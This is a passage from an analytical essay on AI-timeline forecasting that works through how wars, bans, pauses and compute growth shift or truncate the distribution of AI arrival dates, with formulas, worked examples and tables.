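In the online debate about the estimate, one critic suspected that it double-counted some delays. Wars can cause depressions, and depressions can contribute to wars, as the years 1914 to 1945 suggest. The critic would have preferred a single factor for all delays.

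The authors replied that the worst wars, pandemics and recessions of the past century looked fairly independent to them. They said they had tried to estimate each factor assuming the other interruptions did not happen. They also pointed out that anyone estimating a single factor would still have to start from separate rates for wars, pandemics and so on.

Multiplying the factors is correct even when the events depend on each other, as long as each factor is conditional on the ones before it. So the objection is about whether the inputs are conditional in this way. The 10% for depressions, at least, comes from the whole historical record, with no deduction for depressions that a war or a pandemic would cause.

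If the five chances of missing the deadline (30%, 10%, 30%, 10% and 5%) are treated as stand-alone figures, no dependence between them could raise the final estimate to 1%. If they overlapped as much as possible, the combined factor would be 70% instead of 38%, and the final estimate would be 0.74%. If no two of them ever happened together, the combined factor would be 15% and the final estimate 0.16%.

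A single factor also lets a forecaster account for the combined delay from several interruptions. Another critic said that setbacks like these make AGI harder rather than impossible, and that they should be added up. Suppose AGI would arrive three years before the deadline without interruptions, and regulation and a later war each delay it by two years. Neither delay alone would make AGI miss the deadline, but together they would. A forecaster who asks separately whether each interruption would make AGI late will wrongly count this future as one in which it arrives on time. Estimating the total delay and checking whether it exceeds three years avoids this error.

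### Dependence on technical progress

Several critics argued that the interruption factors did not fit the technical ones. One technical factor assumes a massive expansion of chip production worldwide, which would probably make Taiwan matter much less and a war over it less damaging. The authors called this a great criticism and accepted that today's concentration of chipmaking might have influenced them too much.

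Another critic doubted that losing TSMC, Taiwan's leading chipmaker, would matter so much, because Samsung and Intel were only a generation or two behind. The authors answered that AI companies would need a handful of years to redesign their chips and find enough factory capacity. If AGI was otherwise due in the last five or ten years before the deadline, they said, such a delay might have a 50% chance of pushing it past 2043. Their original estimate used 75%, which also covers nuclear war. Using 50% instead would make the war factor 80% and the final estimate 0.46%.

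Critics made similar points about regulation and depressions. Strict regulation would also slow algorithms and hardware, so it is less likely in a world where both have advanced as far as the technical factors require. If AGI were close, investors would have strong reasons to keep funding it through a financial crisis. One critic thought perhaps one crisis in ten would cause a serious delay, compared with the paper's estimate of one in two. This would raise the depression factor to 99% and the final estimate to 0.42%.

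These objections are about inputs, but one critic also questioned the order of events. The critic argued that if the technical steps all come together only just before 2043, a war has hardly any time to interrupt them, so the chance of interruption should be small. The authors clarified that interruptions don't have to come after the technical steps. The technical factors give the chance of AGI by 2043 if nothing interrupts progress, and the other five give the chance that nothing interrupts it in a world otherwise on track for AGI by then.

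This clarification makes the multiplication valid but the inputs harder to estimate, because the forecaster has to leave every war and ban out of the technical factors and then judge how likely a war would be in a world that is about to build AGI.

### Events that bring arrival forward

The method can only lower the baseline, since no factor can be above 100%. One critic proposed a more symmetric version that also includes events that speed progress up. If F is the chance of being on track for the deadline, g the chance that nothing interrupts progress, and r the chance that some event rescues a world that was not on track, then

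P(arrival by the deadline) = F × g + (1 − F) × r

The critic gave three examples of such events: an international race to build AGI, scientific breakthroughs by an early and expensive AGI, and an economic boom that greatly increases investment. If each has a 5% chance, there is a 14% chance of at least one. The authors' technical factors leave about 99% of worlds off track, so including these events raises the estimate from 0.4% to over 14%. Even at 1% each, the estimate would be 3.3%.

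The authors agreed that they had not given these events an explicit probability and that doing so would be very reasonable. The critic also acknowledged that the comparison is weaker if AGI by 2043 is as hard as the authors think. Worlds that are on track would then be only just on track, while many others would miss the date by decades, so delaying AGI would be much easier than rescuing it. The critic's calculation also assumes that nothing interrupts the rescued worlds. If they faced the same 62% chance of interruption as the others, the 14% would fall to 5.7%.

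This objection changes the result most when the baseline probability is low. In the shared example, 59% of worlds are on track for a deadline ten years away. The possible four-year delay reduces this to 55%, and a 14% chance that the other worlds still meet the deadline raises it to 61%. A forecaster also has to consider whether the same event could raise the probability as well as lower it. One critic thought there was a 20% chance that an invasion of Taiwan would make AGI by 2043 more likely.

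### How the 2023 inputs have aged

Several of the forecasts that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders collected have now passed their deadlines: a 5% chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2025, an 11% chance of a blockade by then, and a 5% chance that someone would kill people with a nuclear weapon in 2023. None of these events happened, but that is little evidence of whether the forecasts were good, since they all gave the events low probabilities.

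With only about 16 years left before 2043, the paper's constant rate of severe war gives a 34% chance of one starting by then, instead of 40%. If 75% of such wars would still make AGI miss the deadline, the probability that war doesn't derail AGI rises from 70% to about 75%.

The assumption about slack may be more outdated. The authors wrote soon after the release of GPT-4, when they thought that AI had little ability to plan and could not learn continuously. By 2026, Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project considered an automated coder more likely than not by January 2030. An automated coder is much easier to achieve than cheap AI that can do nearly all human work, including physical work, so his forecast doesn't directly contradict theirs. But someone who now expects transformative AGI in 2035 would have at least seven years of slack, so a four-year delay would not push it past 2043,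 even if the risk of war were as high as the authors thought.

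## A random delay added to the arrival date

A war that stops chip production for four years postpones AI but doesn't prevent it. If every interruption is like this, AI still arrives in every future, but later in some of them.

### A single delay

T is still the baseline arrival time, but D now stands for the delay in years, not for a deadline. The new arrival time is T + D. (The delay is how much later AI arrives, which can differ from how long work stops.)

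Suppose that D is independent of T, so that the length of the delay has nothing to do with how hard AI is to build. For AI to arrive by year t after a delay of x years, it must have been due by year t − x. If g(x) is the density of the delay, averaging over all possible delays gives

P(T + D ≤ t) = ∫₀ᵗ F(t − x) g(x) dx

Mathematicians call this a convolution, the standard way to find the distribution of a sum of two independent random quantities. The result is an average of many copies of the baseline curve, each shifted right by one possible delay and weighted by the chance of that delay.

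If the delay can take only a few values, the integral becomes a short sum. Take a 20% chance of a five-year delay:

P(T + D ≤ t) = 0.8 F(t) + 0.2 F(t − 5)

In the shared example, the futures without a delay contribute 80% of 59.4%, or 47.5 points, to the chance of arrival by year 10. In the delayed futures, AI arrives by year 10 only if it was originally due by year 5, which has a 26.4% chance, so they add 20% of 26.4%, or 5.3 points. The total chance of arrival is 53% by year 10 and 89% by year 20. Including the possible delay moves the median from 8.4 years to 9.5 and the 90th percentile from 19.4 to 20.8.

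Both copies of the curve eventually reach 100%, so their average does too. This is the main difference from a derailment hazard of 2% a year, which limits the eventual chance of arrival to 83%. The two models give similar results early on, and both put the chance of arrival by year 10 at 53%. By year 20, the chance is 89% with the delay and 77% with the derailment hazard.

### A certain delay and a possible one

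The chance of an early arrival depends heavily on whether the delay can be zero. A public exchange about *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* (2023) was mainly about this issue. The essay originally gave transformative AI a 2% chance of arriving before 2030. A critic pointed out that Tom Davidson's model of AI takeoff gave 28% with aggressive inputs. The author replied that Davidson's model left out regulation, wars and deliberate slowdowns, and that even a delay of about four years would produce a very different distribution. The author also expected robots to take longer.

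The critic agreed that such delays could explain a later median, but not a probability 14 times lower. There was at least a 20% chance, the critic thought, of no significant delay at all. If delays are independent of technical progress, this puts a floor under the early probabilities:

P(T + D ≤ t) ≥ P(D = 0) × F(t)

With the critic's figures, the floor is 20% of 28%, or 5.6%. The author conceded that 3–6% would have been more reasonable and raised the published figure to 5%, and later to 18%. The author attributed part of the later change to the plotting tool, which made it hard to draw a curve that rose steeply after 2026.

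The same is true of the shared example. A guaranteed four-year delay leaves a 1.8% chance of arrival by year 5. An 80% chance of a five-year delay also averages four years, but it leaves a 5.3% chance because there is a 20% chance of no delay.

### Why means add and medians don't

The mean of T + D is the mean of T plus the mean of D, even if the delay depends on the arrival date. A 20% chance of a five-year delay adds one year on average, so the mean arrival time in the shared example goes from 10 years to 11.

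Medians don't follow this rule. The median delay is zero because four futures in five have no delay, but the median arrival time still rises from 8.4 years to 9.5. It rises because some futures that would have arrived before 8.4 years are delayed until after it.

The same mistake is easy to make whenever a forecast has several steps. One such forecast, a model by Lifland and Jurkovic, starts when AI matches the best humans on a benchmark of AI research tasks, then adds up the months needed to close seven gaps between the benchmark and real work. Lifland's median for learning to work without outside feedback was 6 months, with an 80% range of 0.8 to 45. His median for becoming fast and cheap enough was 6.9 months, with a range of 1 to 48.

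The two medians add up to about 13 months. If the gaps were independent, the median of their sum would be higher, about 19 months, because each gap has a small chance of being long enough to make the total very long. Lifland and Jurkovic thought that if one step was difficult for an AI, the others probably would be too, so they drew the gaps with a correlation of 0.7, which lowers the median of the sum to about 15 months. The correlation doesn't change the mean of the sum, which is about 42 months because each gap has a mean of a little over 20.

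Adding other percentiles causes a similar error. *My AI Opinions*, a 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2027 and a 25% chance that AI surpasses the top human geniuses in most fields less than a year after AGI. If the two waits are independent, the chance that both are this short is far lower than 25%, so these figures do not imply a 25% chance of such an AI by 2028.

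### When the delay depends on the arrival date

Convolution requires T and D to be independent. If they aren't, the same delays can produce quite different curves. For example, a five-year delay might always hit the earliest fifth of arrivals, as a ban might if rapid progress alarmed governments. In the shared example, these are the futures in which AI was due within 4.1 years. The chance of arrival by year 5 drops to 6%, compared with 21% if the one-in-five delay is independent. By year 10, all of the delayed AIs have arrived, so the chance is 59%, the same as in the baseline.

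If the delay affects the latest arrivals instead, the chance of arrival by year 10 is also 59%, but the chance by year 20 is 80%, compared with 89% for an independent delay. The mean is 11 years in all these cases.

*My AI Opinions* provides estimates that a delay model could use, and a reason to doubt that the delay is independent of the original arrival date. It forecasts a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045, assuming no nuclear war or similar catastrophe and no international pause. It separately gives a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree on a well-designed pause while humans can still stop AI, and suggests that such a pause could gain 20 to 50 years.

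The post doesn't combine these figures. If every such pause came before AGI, delayed it by 20 years and were independent of T, the chance of AGI by 2034 would fall from 50% to 30%. The chance by 2045 would be 45%, and the median would be around 2046. This calculation overstates the effect, because the post puts the point of no return some years after AGI, so many of the pauses could start after AGI had arrived. The post also treats pauses as more likely if AI takes longer, partly because there would be more time for accidents that scare people, so the delays would mostly affect scenarios in which AGI was already late.

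### Interruptions that can recur

If a model adds a single delay that is independent of the arrival date, an AI due next month has the same 20% chance of a five-year delay as an AI due in 30 years. This is reasonable for an event that will soon either happen or not, such as a pause already under negotiation, but it poorly describes wars or pandemics, which could occur in any year and more than once.

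Suppose interruptions start at a rate of λ per year of work, and each causes a random delay with the same distribution as D. In a future where AI needs T years of work, the number of interruptions follows a Poisson distribution with mean λT. Statisticians call the total delay a compound Poisson variable, because both the number of interruptions and the length of each are random.

The mean is easy to find. A future with T years of work has λT interruptions on average, and each costs E[D] years, so the expected delay is λT × E[D]. Adding this to T and averaging over all futures gives

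mean arrival time = E[T] × (1 + λE[D])

If interruptions occur at a rate of 2% a year and each lasts five years, λE[D] is 0.1. Each year of work then takes 1.1 years on average, so the mean arrival time for ten years of work is 11 years, the same as for the one-off delay.

To get the whole curve when each interruption costs exactly five years, split the futures by their number of interruptions, n. A future with n interruptions meets the date t only if its work takes no more than t − 5n years:

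P(arrival by t) = Σₙ ∫₀^(t−5n) f(s) × exp(−λs)(λs)ⁿ/n! ds

By year 10, futures with no interruption contribute 53.3 percentage points to the chance of arrival and those with one interruption contribute 1.5, for a total of 55%. By year 20, futures with no interruption contribute 77.2 points, those with one contribute 9.6 and those with two contribute 0.4, for a total of 87%. The first term in each sum is the chance of arrival when the same 2% hazard causes permanent derailment. The other terms come from futures in which interruptions only delay arrival, where derailment would have prevented it.

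| | Baseline | One-off delay: 20% chance of 5 years | Recurring delays: 2% a year, 5 years each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival by year 5 | 26% | 21% | 25% |
| Arrival by year 10 | 59% | 53% | 55% |
| Arrival by year 20 | 91% | 89% | 87% |
| No arrival by year 40 | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| Median (years) | 8.4 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| 90th percentile (years) | 19.4 | 20.8 | 21.8 |
| Mean (years) | 10 | 11 | 11 |

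The last two columns have the same mean because both models add an average delay of one year. With the one-off delay, the expected delay is one year however much work the AI needs. With recurring delays, it is six months for an AI that needs five years of work and two years for one that needs 20.

Futures that need more years of work have more interruptions because they are exposed for longer. Futures with no interruption need 9.1 years of work on average, those with exactly one need 13.6, and those with two need 18.2. Recurring delays therefore have little effect on the early part of the curve and stretch the late part. The standard deviation of the arrival time is 7.1 years in the baseline, 7.3 with the one-off delay and 8.1 with recurring delays.

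The formula counts interruptions per year of work, so a new one can't start while another is under way. If a war could also break out during a pandemic pause and add another five years, the mean would be E[T]/(1 − λE[D]), or 11.1 years. The two formulas give nearly the same result at 2% a year, but at 10% a year the first gives 15 years and the second gives 20.

### Adjustments by judgment

Forecasters often allow for delays by moving their dates by hand. *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, an older forum post, reworks Cotra's model with different inputs and gets a best-guess median of 2036. It then adjusts the inputs for things the model left out, including wars, pandemics and economic disruption, and gets a median of 2041. The 10th percentile moves by about three years and the 75th by about six.

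Recurring delays would produce a shift that grows towards later dates. But the author also included unknown unknowns and uncertainty about technical trends, which widen a forecast in much the same way, so we can't tell how much of the shift came from interruptions. (The author has since moved to a median of 2030 or earlier.) The model predicts only when enough computing power will be available. The author guessed that there might be a further delay of up to four years while the system is built and trained and starts to affect the economy.

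Lifland and Jurkovic also made a final adjustment for factors outside their models, such as geopolitics and the state of the economy. Lifland's median moved from 2028 in the gaps model to 2030, and Jurkovic's from 2027 to 2028. The median for three forecasters from the company FutureSearch moved from 2032 to 2033. A delay could explain these shifts, but Jurkovic's 90th percentile moved from 2044 to 2040. Adding a delay cannot make any percentile earlier, so he must have changed something else too. He may have given some weight to the pair's simpler model, which put his 90th percentile at 2033.

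Such adjustments are small compared with changes to the baseline. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which replaced the 2025 forecast, put full automation of coding about three to five years later, largely because its estimate of how much AI would speed up AI research before then was lower. In the shared example, a five-year interruption would need a 60–100% chance of occurring to move the mean that far.

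### How long each interruption lasts

The calculations so far have assumed that an interruption delays arrival by exactly five years. Real delays would vary, so the forecaster has to choose a distribution for their length. The next table keeps the 20% chance of a single delay and the five-year average, and changes only the shape of the distribution.

An exponential delay has a 20% chance of ending each year, however long it has already lasted. The logarithm of a lognormal delay follows a bell curve, here with a standard deviation of 1, and 80% of these delays last between about 10 months and 11 years. Under the power law, every delay lasts at least 1.67 years, and the chance that it exceeds x years is (1.67/x)^1.5, so doubling x divides the chance by 2.8.

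| Delay, if there is one (mean 5 years) | Median delay | Arrival by year 10 | Arrival by year 20 | No arrival by year 50 | No arrival by year 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 5.0 years | 53% | 89% | 1 in 1,500 | 1 in 18 million |
| Exponential | 3.5 years | 54% | 88% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 8 million |
| Lognormal | 3.0 years | 54% | 88% | 1 in 530 | 1 in 13,000 |
| Power law | 2.6 years | 55% | 89% | 1 in 410 | 1 in 2,000 |

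Choosing between a fixed delay and a power law changes the results by at most two percentage points in the first 20 years, so someone who only wants the chance of AI by a date in that period can save some effort by using the fixed delay. But by year 100, the wait is about 9,000 times as likely to be continuing under the power law as under the fixed delay.

The power law also gives the highest chance of arrival by year 10. Its mean stays at five years only if many short delays balance a few enormous ones, so in most futures the delay is short. A forecaster who thinks interruptions have a heavy tail, but has estimated their length from typical cases, should therefore raise the mean instead of keeping it fixed.

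The far tail of T + D follows the heavier of the tails of T and D. In the shared example, the baseline's tail shrinks at close to 20% a year, so the work alone almost never takes 100 years. With power-law delays, nearly all the futures with no arrival by year 100 combine an ordinary wait of about a decade with one very long delay. The chance of no arrival by year 100 is therefore 0.051%, almost the same as the 0.050% chance of a delay longer than 90 years.

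If the baseline has a heavier tail than the delay, adding the delay hardly changes the probabilities of late arrival. Lifland's updated gaps model had a median of 2030 and an 80% range from 2026 to 2095. A 20% chance of losing five years would move the upper end of that range, which is 65 years after the median, by at most five years. The shape of the delay matters most for baselines that confidently predict early arrival, because almost all of their probability for late dates comes from interruptions.

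There is little evidence for choosing between these shapes. *My AI Opinions* notes that the self-driving car company Waymo has faced a regulatory delay of about five years, but a handful of such cases is too few to estimate how often a delay lasts 50 years. If the power law is slightly heavier, with an exponent of 1 or less instead of 1.5, even the mean delay is infinite. The formula for the mean arrival time is then useless, although the median and all other percentiles are still finite.

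### Delays that may never end

Some interruptions, such as a ban, might last five years or forever, and nobody could tell which at the start. If interruptions recur at rate λ and each has a probability q of never ending, the model contains a derailment hazard of λq. With λ at 2% a year and q at 10%, the eventual chance of arrival in the shared example is 98%.

If a one-off delay has a 20% chance of happening and, if it happens, the same one-in-ten chance of being permanent, then AI never arrives in 2% of futures. The eventual chance of arrival is again 98%, but this time the same share is lost whether AI would have arrived early or late.

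An interruption that lasts 1,000 years has the same effect on the chance of arrival at any date in the next century as a permanent one. The two differ only in the chance of eventual arrival, which is still 100% with the 1,000-year delay.

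## Why a pause and the delay it causes differ in length

The last section treated the delay as a known number of years to add to the arrival date. But forecasters usually start from how long an interruption will stop work, and a war that stops work for four years could delay AI by two years or by eight. If δ is the length of the pause, then

delay = δ + (time the remaining work takes after the pause) − (time it would have taken without a pause)

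If people resume where they stopped and work at the old speed, the last two terms cancel and the delay equals the pause. If the interruption destroyed chips or scattered the staff, people have to repeat some of the work and the delay is longer than the pause. If companies kept installing chips during the pause, the remaining work goes faster and the delay is shorter than the pause. If growth is slower afterwards, the delay keeps increasing until AI arrives.

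### Resuming and starting over

Since the 1960s, operations researchers have studied how long a job takes on a machine that breaks down. *Completion times of jobs on two-state service processes and their asymptotic behavior* (Baykal-Gürsoy, Figueroa-Candia and Duan, 2025) traces the subject to Gaver, who considered machines that, after a repair, resume the job, start it again from the beginning, or drop it and take a different one of the same kind. *Asymptotic Behavior of Total Times For Jobs That Must Start Over* (2007) gives the example of a user who has to start copying a file again because a transmission error aborted the copy and discarded the data already received.

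In *On Modeling the Performance and Reliability of Multi-Mode Computer Systems*, Kulkarni, Nicola and Trivedi combine these cases in one model that keeps a running total of useful work. The total rises at a rate that depends on the machine's state. After an interruption, it either stays where it was or drops to zero, and the job is complete when the total reaches the amount of work required. The machine can also enter a state in which it never works again, so the job may never finish. For AI, such a model could include slowdowns, pauses, lost work and permanent derailment.

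The next table applies each rule to the shared example, with interruptions at a rate of 2% per year of work. The first results column counts only the work people have to repeat, and the second adds a five-year stop for each interruption.

| After each interruption | Mean arrival, no time stopped | Mean arrival, five years stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Work resumes where it stopped | 10.0 years | 11.0 years |
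| A fresh attempt, which may need more or less work | 10.5 years | 11.6 years |
| The same work again from the last breakthrough | 11.1 years | 12.2 years |
| The same work again from the very beginning | 11.7 years | 12.9 years |

A fresh attempt causes less delay than repeating the same work because a long job may be replaced by a shorter one. Which assumption is more realistic depends on why the arrival date is uncertain. If the date depends on luck, such as who happens to have the right idea, a second attempt could go much faster. But if AI needs 40 years of work and nobody knows it yet, the second attempt will need 40 years too.

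Starting over after interruptions delays long jobs proportionally more than short ones. If a job needs T uninterrupted years and interruptions come at a rate λ, it takes (exp(λT) − 1)/λ years on average, not counting time stopped. At 2% a year, a 5-year job takes 5.3 years and a 40-year job takes 61. In the shared example, the mean becomes infinite if the interruption rate is 20% a year or more, although AI still arrives eventually. Baykal-Gürsoy and colleagues credit Gaver with first noticing that the mean or the variance may not exist when jobs start over. They show that starting over can produce a power-law tail even if the machine keeps working slowly during interruptions.

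It's hard to think of an interruption that would send AI research back to the beginning and still let it recover within decades. Researchers have published many of their methods, and companies can keep copies of their models in several places. These records work like the checkpoints in *Asymptotic efficiency of restart and checkpointing* (2018), where a failed task resumes from the last saved point. In the shared example, saving the first breakthrough removes about a third of the time added by starting over. Specialized factories and staff with unpublished knowledge are harder to save this way.

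### When computing power grows during the pause

So far, we have assumed that people work at the same speed before and after an interruption. *Time inhomogeneity in longest gap and longest run problems* (2015) considers machines whose speed depends on "the clock on the wall". This describes AI research better, because AI research needs a lot of computing power, or compute. If companies continue to build data centers during a pause, researchers will have more compute after the pause than before it.

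Gan works out the consequences in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. As in Gan's hazard model, the path runs from automated coding to AI that surpasses top human experts and takes 18 months at full speed. Compute grows at a constant rate G, whatever the lab does:

K(t) = K₀ exp(Gt)

Gan assumes that it doubles every six months. If F is the capability of the best model and x is the share of compute that goes to research on stronger models, capability increases at the speed

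dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

The factor φ(F) rises with capability because better models can do research faster. The exponent ε, or elasticity, measures how much extra compute helps. Gan sets it to 1/2, so a lab needs four times as much compute to double its research speed. If x stays the same, research capacity (xK)^ε grows at the rate γ = εG, doubling every year.

Because φ depends only on capability, moving from one capability level to another always takes the same total amount of research capacity, added up over time. We can therefore ignore φ when we calculate the delay. Measured in units of the research capacity at the start, the whole path needs

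∫₀^T₀ exp(γt) dt = (exp(γT₀) − 1)/γ

where T₀ is the length of the path at full speed. If the lab pauses for the first δ months and finishes at T′, it does all its research between δ and T′, which gives a total of (exp(γT′) − exp(γδ))/γ. The two totals must be equal, so

T′ = (1/γ) ln(exp(γT₀) + exp(γδ) − 1)

A 12-month pause at the start of the 18-month path delays the end by only 5.2 months, the same figure as in Gan's appendix. Research capacity reaches 2 times its starting level after 12 months and 2.83 times after 18, so T′ is 12 × log₂(2.83 + 2 − 1), or 23.2 months.

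A "starting month" is the amount of research the lab could do in one month with its original capacity. The full path takes 31.7 starting months, and the lab misses 17.3 of them during the pause. By month 18 it works 2.83 times as fast as at the start, and at that speed it would make up the missing research in 6.1 months. Because it keeps getting faster, it needs only 5.2.

A pause later in the path costs more, because the lab misses months in which it would have done more research. If the pause starts in month z, the formula becomes

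T′ = (1/γ) ln(exp(γT₀) + exp(γz)(exp(γδ) − 1))

| Length of pause | Delay if it starts at once | Starts after 6 months | Starts after 12 months | Starts just before the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.4 months | 3.3 months | 4.4 months | 6 months |
| 12 months | 5.2 months | 7.0 months | 9.3 months | 12 months |
| 24 months | 12.5 months | 15.9 months | 19.7 months | 24 months |
| 60 months | 43.0 months | 48.5 months | 54.2 months | 60 months |

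Working faster can't save more time than the work would have taken, so a five-year pause at the start still causes a delay of more than three and a half years. The formula also implies that the lab would then complete the whole 18-month path in just under a month. That's hard to believe, since some experiments take weeks however many chips a lab has. But a sudden jump after a long pause is a serious worry in general. Gan cites a warning from the AI Futures Project that progress could be very fast after an international agreement ends, if a lot of idle compute has built up in the meantime.

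### Which arrival the pause delays

The same pause delays different milestones by different amounts. With a 12-month pause at the start, a milestone due in month 1 comes 11.5 months late, one due in month 6 comes 9.3 months late, and the end comes 5.2 months late. A forecaster who uses the 5.2-month figure for an earlier milestone will underestimate the delay.

A pause may even come after the forecast event. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) discusses Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China pause in 2035, with AI at the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. This five-year pause wouldn't delay the arrival of AI at that level, but it would delay anything much more capable.

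The lab can also choose how much of the extra compute to use for catching up. Gan calculates that after a 12-month pause, it could follow its original path with one eighth of its compute instead of one half and use the rest for safety research. Every milestone would then arrive exactly 12 months late. So a pause of this length could delay the end by anything from 5.2 to 12 months, depending on the lab's choice.

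### How far to trust the 5.2 months

Gan describes the inputs as judgments and assumptions rather than estimates. The delay depends on the length of the path, because a longer path gives compute more time to grow. A 12-month pause at the start delays the end by 8.1 months if the path takes 9 months, but by 2.0 months if it takes 36. If the path takes 18 months and compute doubles every year instead of every six months, the delay is 7.6 months.

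Using the same formula for a forecast that covers decades would be a mistake. On a ten-year path, it would turn a five-year pause at the start into a delay of about two weeks. That result assumes compute doubles every six months, growing about a million-fold in ten years, so that nearly all the research happens at the very end. Before AI can automate coding, research also depends more on people, whose numbers don't grow that fast.

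The most important assumption is that the pause does not affect the growth of compute. This could hold for an agreement that stops the training of stronger models but lets companies serve customers, since they would still have a reason to buy chips. A war that shut down Taiwan's chip factories would slow that growth. A ban might also slow construction, because investors would have less reason to pay for data centers whose main purpose is illegal.

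The formula is easy to adapt. For a pause at the start, let m be research capacity when work restarts, divided by research capacity when it stopped. If growth then returns to its old rate, the work takes another u months, where

exp(γu) = 1 + (exp(γT₀) − 1)/m

and the delay is δ + u − T₀. The following table uses the 18-month path and a 12-month pause.

| Compute during the pause | Research capacity at restart, m | Delay |
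|---|---|---|
| Doubles every six months, as before | 2.00 | 5.2 months |
| Doubles once in the year | 1.41 | 8.4 months |
| Stays the same | 1.00 | 12.0 months |
| Falls by half | 0.71 | 16.1 months |
| Falls by three quarters | 0.50 | 20.6 months |

The same 12-month stop can therefore cause a delay of five months or almost 21. A forecaster who has already worked hard to estimate how long a war would last may learn more by estimating how it would affect the chips.

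Growth in compute also reduces the delay caused by a slowdown. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan considers a lab that never stops but cuts the share of its compute devoted to research from 50% to 25%. The path then takes 22.1 months instead of 18. If the supply of compute were fixed, with the same elasticity, halving the share would lengthen the path by about 41%, to 25.5 months.

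### Slower growth afterwards

Some interruptions cause most of their delay after work restarts, as the long slump in US patent applications after the Great Depression suggests. In AI, an economic crisis or a divided chip market could slow the growth of compute for many years.

In Gan's model, suppose an event stops no work but makes compute double every year from then on instead of every six months. The 18-month path then takes 22.5 months, a delay of 4.5 months without any pause. If the event also causes a 12-month pause in which compute does not grow, the total delay is 16.5 months.

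The delay increases with the amount of work left. If the path would have taken 36 months at the old rate of growth, slower growth alone delays the end by 16 months. The convolution from the last section can't represent this with a single independent delay, because the delay is longer in futures where AI is further away.

Suppose that, in the shared example, an event today makes all later progress 20% slower. Every wait is then 25% longer, so the mean arrival time rises from 10 years to 12.5. A fixed delay of 2.5 years would give the same mean.

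| | Baseline | Fixed delay of 2.5 years | Progress 20% slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival by year 10 | 59% | 44% | 48% |
| Arrival by year 20 | 91% | 86% | 83% |
| 90th percentile | 19.4 years | 21.9 years | 24.3 years |

Early arrival is more likely under slower progress than under the fixed delay, but so is a very long wait. To model slower progress, the forecaster should stretch the baseline instead of shifting it.

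### How the length of the pause depends on compute

The compute growth that helps a lab catch up may also end a pause early. *Agreements Have a Clock* models a country that starts six months behind the leader. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because it has been getting 81% of its progress from the leader's ideas and this help fades as the gap closes. But if both countries pause while their compute keeps growing, the follower could catch up faster by secretly restarting the longer the pause lasts. After 24 months, it would need only 5.7 months.

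Each country then has less time to respond to cheating, so both have to spend more on monitoring. In Gan's example, after 18.9 months monitoring becomes too expensive to sustain a voluntary agreement. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement can last 31.8 months, and if it costs twice as much, the countries can't sustain one. These durations depend on assumed values for what each country gains and loses.

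A forecaster who treats the length of a pause and the speed of catch-up as independent may include some unlikely futures. For example, a planned five-year pause at the start of the 18-month path would delay its end by 43 months. If the agreement collapsed after 18.9 months, the delay would be only 9.2 months. Countries could make the agreement last longer by also stopping the growth of compute, but then they would have no extra compute for catching up, so the delay would be as long as the pause.

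### Why short company pauses are a poor guide

We can infer little about the effects of a war or an international ban from a few weeks' pause in training at one company. During a pause that short, the company can keep its staff, chips and suppliers, and its researchers can plan the next experiments. In Gan's model, a one-month pause delays the end of the path by about 11 days if it comes at the start and by almost a month if it comes just before the end. Neither figure includes the effect of losing people or factories, which could cause most of the delay from an interruption lasting years.

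A timeline predicts when the first company will succeed, so the delay from a pause depends on whether competitors keep working. If a rival is six months behind and makes progress without the leader's help, a pause by the leader alone can't delay the first arrival by more than six months. A rival that relies on the leader's ideas would slow down too, so the delay could be longer. The pause would still delay the company that stopped by much more than it delays the first arrival.

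## A share of probability for never

However long a delay lasts, AI still arrives at the end of it. A forecaster who thinks AI may never arrive can set aside a fixed share of the total probability for that outcome. With probability π, arrival follows the baseline distribution. With probability 1 − π, the never-share, it doesn't happen at any date. The chance of arrival by year t is then

P(arrival by t) = πF(t)

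The whole baseline curve shrinks by the same proportion, so the forecaster needs only one new number and doesn't have to estimate when something might go wrong.

### Percentiles, medians and means

In the shared example, a derailment hazard of 2% a year gives a 17.4% chance of derailment before arrival. Suppose the forecaster instead sets the probability of no arrival directly at 17.4%.

| | Baseline | With a 17.4% never-share |
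|---|---|---|
| Arrival by year 5 | 26% | 22% |
| Arrival by year 10 | 59% | 49% |
| Arrival by year 20 | 91% | 75% |
| Arrival ever | 100% | 83% |
| 10th percentile | 2.7 years | 3.0 years |
| Median | 8.4 years | 10.2 years |
| 75th percentile | 13.5 years | 19.9 years |
| 90th percentile | 19.4 years | none |

Setting πF(t) = q gives F(t) = q/π, so percentile q of the new distribution is percentile q/π of the baseline. For example, the new median is the date when the baseline reaches 50/82.6, or 60.5%. The median exists only if π is at least one half. In the shared example, π must be more than one half because the baseline approaches 100% without reaching it.

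| Never-share | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 45% | 49% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median (years) | 8.4 | 9.3 | 10.6 | 12.5 | 16.2 | 20.0 | 29.3 |

Raising the probability that AI never arrives from 0% to 10% moves the median arrival date by less than a year, but raising it from 40% to 49% moves the date by 13 years. When a forecaster sets this probability at nearly 50%, the median depends far more on it than on the technical forecast.

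Among the futures in which AI arrives, arrival times have the same distribution as in the baseline, with a mean of 10 years and a median of 8.4. A derailment hazard of 2% a year would lower that mean to 9.1 years.

If "never" has any probability above zero, the overall mean is infinite. Replacing "never" with a very late date doesn't help, because the mean then depends almost entirely on a number the forecaster made up. In the shared example, the mean is 182 years if "never" is replaced with 1,000 years, and 1,744 years if it is replaced with 10,000.

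In *What do you mean by a two year AGI timeline* (April 2026), Koby Lewis therefore considers reading such a phrase in two other ways, as the mean among futures in which AGI arrives or as the median or some other percentile. Lewis guesses that most people mean the median, since the prediction platforms Metaculus and Manifold, Epoch AI and a regular survey of AI experts all use it.

If the probability of "never" is 17.4%, these two readings give almost the same answer in the shared example: 10 years and 10.2 years. If it is 40%, the first is still 10 years but the second is 16.2. Lewis suggests that people state which summary they are using, and give their probability of "never" if it isn't negligible.

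### What "never" can stand for

In 2020, users of the forum LessWrong posted and explained their probability distributions in *Forecasting thread AI timelines*. The software they used combined "never" with "after 2100", but several users explained why they had given "never" some probability.

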